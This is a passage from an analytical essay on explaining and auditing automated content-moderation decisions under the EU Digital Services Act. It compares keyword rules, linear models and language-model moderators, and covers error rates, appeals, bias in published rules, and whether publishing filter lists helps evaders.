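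In practice, many statements explain little. Platforms send copies to a public database, which listed more than 4.7 billion of them in November 2026. *Record Sufficiency* (Brandes, 2026) examined 25 statements, each from a different platform. In 18, no free text explained why the item fell under the rule, and on a stricter reading the number was 24. The one that passed both readings was for a browser extension, removed because it requested two named permissions that it did not use. Another had the French word for "empty" in the required field for the facts, so requiring a field evidently does not guarantee an answer. The sample is tiny, a language model did the coding with Brandes checking it, and the notices that users receive may contain more than the database entries.

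### Three explanations of one removal

Suppose the cooking forum automatically removes "You clown, this recipe needs salt". Most of the statement would be the same whichever classifier the forum used. The forum would tell the member that it deleted the comment, that software found the comment and made the decision, that section 2 of the policy forbids insults against members, and that the member can complain. Only the explanation of why the comment breaks section 2 would differ.

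| Classifier | Explanation the forum could send |
|---|---|
| Keyword program | Your comment contains "You clown". We treat calling a member a clown, donkey or muppet as an insult under section 2. |
| Linear model | Your comment scored 1.1, and we remove comments that score more than 1.0. "Clown" added 1.5 and "you" added 0.4. "Recipe" took off 0.6 and "salt" took off 0.2. |
| Language-model moderator | Your comment calls another member a clown while criticising their recipe. This is an insult under section 2, and you were not quoting anyone. |

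The keyword program's explanation would probably satisfy Article 17, because it gives a specific fact and connects it to the policy. It is also complete, since nothing else in the comment affected the decision. But the same pattern matches "You clown around so well with your kids!", and the forum would be wrong to call that an insult even though it reported the match correctly. Brandes uses a distinction from legal scholarship between how somebody reached a decision and why the decision is justified. A matching phrase always shows how the program reached its decision, but it justifies the decision only if the pattern fits the policy.

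The linear model's explanation is exact, but most members would not understand it, and section 2 does not mention recipes. The explanation alone would probably fail the requirement of clarity. The forum could write that it removed the comment mainly because of "clown". This is true, because the score would have been −0.4 without that word. No such summary exists for a long comment in which thirty slightly suspicious words add up to 1.1. To explain that removal honestly, the forum would have to say that no single part of the comment broke the rule.

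The language model's explanation looks most like what Article 17 requires. It describes the comment, applies the policy and considers an exception. The member can check each of those points, which is enough for most complaints, but nobody can check whether they led to the verdict. The Act does not expressly require a stated reason to match the calculation behind it. Courts are stricter with public authorities. Brandes describes how American courts judge an agency on the grounds it gave when it acted and distrust reasons it supplies later. A moderator that writes "unsafe" first and its reasons afterwards would do badly by that standard, but platforms are not public authorities.

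Article 17 therefore does not seem to require a transparent classifier, but one is convenient because a program that records the matching phrase can supply the explanation that most of Brandes's 25 statements lacked.

Transparent classifiers have no such advantage under Article 15, because a platform cannot work out an error rate from the rules. It has to label a sample of decisions, as it would for Llama Guard. The Act itself also prescribes no formula for the error rate, so a platform could truthfully publish a figure that leaves out what users would care about. When 1% of texts are violations, a moderator with 80% recall and a 2% false-positive rate gets only 2.2% of all texts wrong, but 71% of its removals are mistakes. Users would care about the second figure, and the platform could publish only the first. Readable rules do allow a more useful report, with a separate error rate for every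 rule.

Readable rules could help most with complaints. The reviewer can see at once that the program matched "you clown" in a sentence about playing with children. The forum can then search its past removals for "you clown around", restore every comment the pattern caught by mistake, and add an exception. With Llama Guard, a successful complaint restores one comment, and the forum would have to rerun the model on other removals to look for similar errors. A persuasive written reason might also mislead the reviewer, as single suggestions misled participants in Sekwenz and colleagues' experiment, although trained staff may resist it better.

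Neither kind of classifier gives the member somebody to talk to, and a list of matching words, however accurate, does not make the member feel heard. *AppealMod*, a 2023 paper on a system for banned Reddit users, cites research in which social media users ranked communication with moderators among the top three ways to improve appeals. It also points out that people judge a procedure partly by whether they feel heard.

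### What the Oversight Board and EFF want

Meta announced in March 2026 that it would use advanced AI models for moderation. The Oversight Board welcomed the prospect of better explanations for users and less distressing work for human reviewers. It also warned about bias, invented output and the models' trouble with sarcasm and coded language. In an inquiry that opened in October, the Board asks for advice on how platforms should inform users about decisions by language models, how appeals should work, and how to test and audit the systems. The Board is looking for ways to make language-model moderation accountable rather than to replace it with readable rules.

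The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital-rights group, is more sceptical of automation. In July 2026, it demanded that companies use automated tools to help human moderators rather than replace them, disclose when and how they use the tools, and audit them regularly for bias, especially in conflict zones and in languages with little training data. EFF also wants human moderators to decide every appeal, while Article 20 requires only that staff supervise the process. It wants lawmakers to avoid rules that force platforms to automate.

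None of EFF's eight recommendations is to use a classifier that people can read. They concern results and remedies, and a platform could meet them with a well-tested black box. EFF's main example also concerns results: documents leaked from Meta showed that algorithms for detecting terrorist content wrongly deleted nonviolent Arabic content 77% of the time. The Digital Services Act might not reveal such a failure, because it requires the largest platforms to break down their accuracy figures by official EU language, and Arabic is not one.

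Simple automated tools such as keyword blacklists and spam filters have also long posed risks to free expression, according to an earlier EFF post.

### Finding and fixing a bad rule

One rule from Wang and colleagues' experiment has flaws that a reader can easily see. It removes any comment that contains a political term together with "kill", "dead" or "violence". Ten of its twelve political terms refer to Republicans or conservatives and two refer to Democrats, so it would remove "Conservatives want more dead children" but keep the same sentence about liberals. It would also remove "A conservative estimate is 40,000 dead a year", which is about statistics.

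Anyone who reads the rule carefully can find both faults. Its author can fix the bias by adding "liberal" and "left-wing", and the other fault by adding an exception for "conservative estimate". Neither change affects comments that do not contain the new phrases. A tester can also find unequal treatment in a language model by swapping the groups in otherwise identical sentences, but in Wang and Song's tests on hate speech, a fuller definition did not clearly fix it. The advantage of readable rules is therefore more in removing discrimination reliably than in finding it.

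That advantage weakens as a classifier grows. A person can read twelve terms but not the 15,000 weights of a linear model. An unfair weight may also belong to a word that looks harmless, such as a spelling typical of one dialect. An auditor would have to test a large table of weights with paired sentences too, though any fault they found would still be easier to trace.

Reading a rule also reveals little about how often it fails. The phrase "conservative estimate" might occur in one comment in a hundred thousand or, under a video on gun deaths, in one in fifty. Missed insults are even harder to estimate, because they don't appear in the list. An audit therefore needs both the rules and a sample of the texts they were applied to, including those that stayed up. Fixing rules also takes effort, because each fix covers only the case somebody noticed. Participants in the filter experiment could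 explain most of their rules' mistakes but failed to raise precision in 15 minutes.

Even so, the investigators of the 2026 AI-agent hacking incident that Kumar and colleagues mention chose to sort messages with simple search patterns drafted with AI help.

### Publishing rules without helping evaders

If the cooking forum publishes its pattern, every member can see that "turnip" is not on the list and that "you're a clown" gets through. Word-based classifiers already miss most attacks that use words new to them, and publishing the pattern would let abusers see which words to use. Statements of reasons reveal the same information more slowly, because each one that quotes a matching phrase reveals an entry on the list.

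However, secrecy protects the forum less than it seems to. A member would need 200 removals to learn a secret list of 200 insults, but can evade it with one insult that is not on the list, and will know this has worked when the comment stays up. New America, a think tank, describes how white supremacists avoided moderation by replacing ethnic slurs with company names such as "Google" and "Yahoo", which they could do without seeing the filter. Publishing the list mainly saves evaders failed attempts, which matters more if each failure risks a ban.

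Whether to publish a rule also depends on who is likely to break it. Many people break rules by accident. The Reddit users who started separate fantasy football threads to ask "should I use" one player or another would probably have posted elsewhere if they had seen the pattern. For rules on formatting, links or off-topic questions, a published pattern works as advice. Publishing is riskier for rules against harassment and fraud, because the people who read them most closely may be the ones they are meant to stop.

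A platform can show those rules to auditors in confidence. The Digital Services Act already requires yearly independent audits of platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, and the auditors have to keep what they learn confidential. A platform may cut details from the public version of the audit report if they would weaken the security of its service, but regulators receive the full text. Regulators can also order the platform to explain the design and logic of its algorithms. The Oversight Board has similarly been able to study Meta's new moderation system early and in confidence.

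Confidential access to the rules helps regulators more than users, who have to trust that the auditor looked carefully. Bloch-Wehba, Fernandez and Morar argue that the law should require audits of AI moderation, and that these should rest on independence, access, publicity and resources. Publicity is hard to combine with a secret word list. A platform could publish the written policy, the exceptions and each rule's error rate, tell every affected user which phrase matched, and show the complete list only to auditors. The platform would still have to add new insults as abusers found them. But an auditor with the list could check whether the list treats conservatives and liberals alike, and run it on any text without asking the platform for a verdict.
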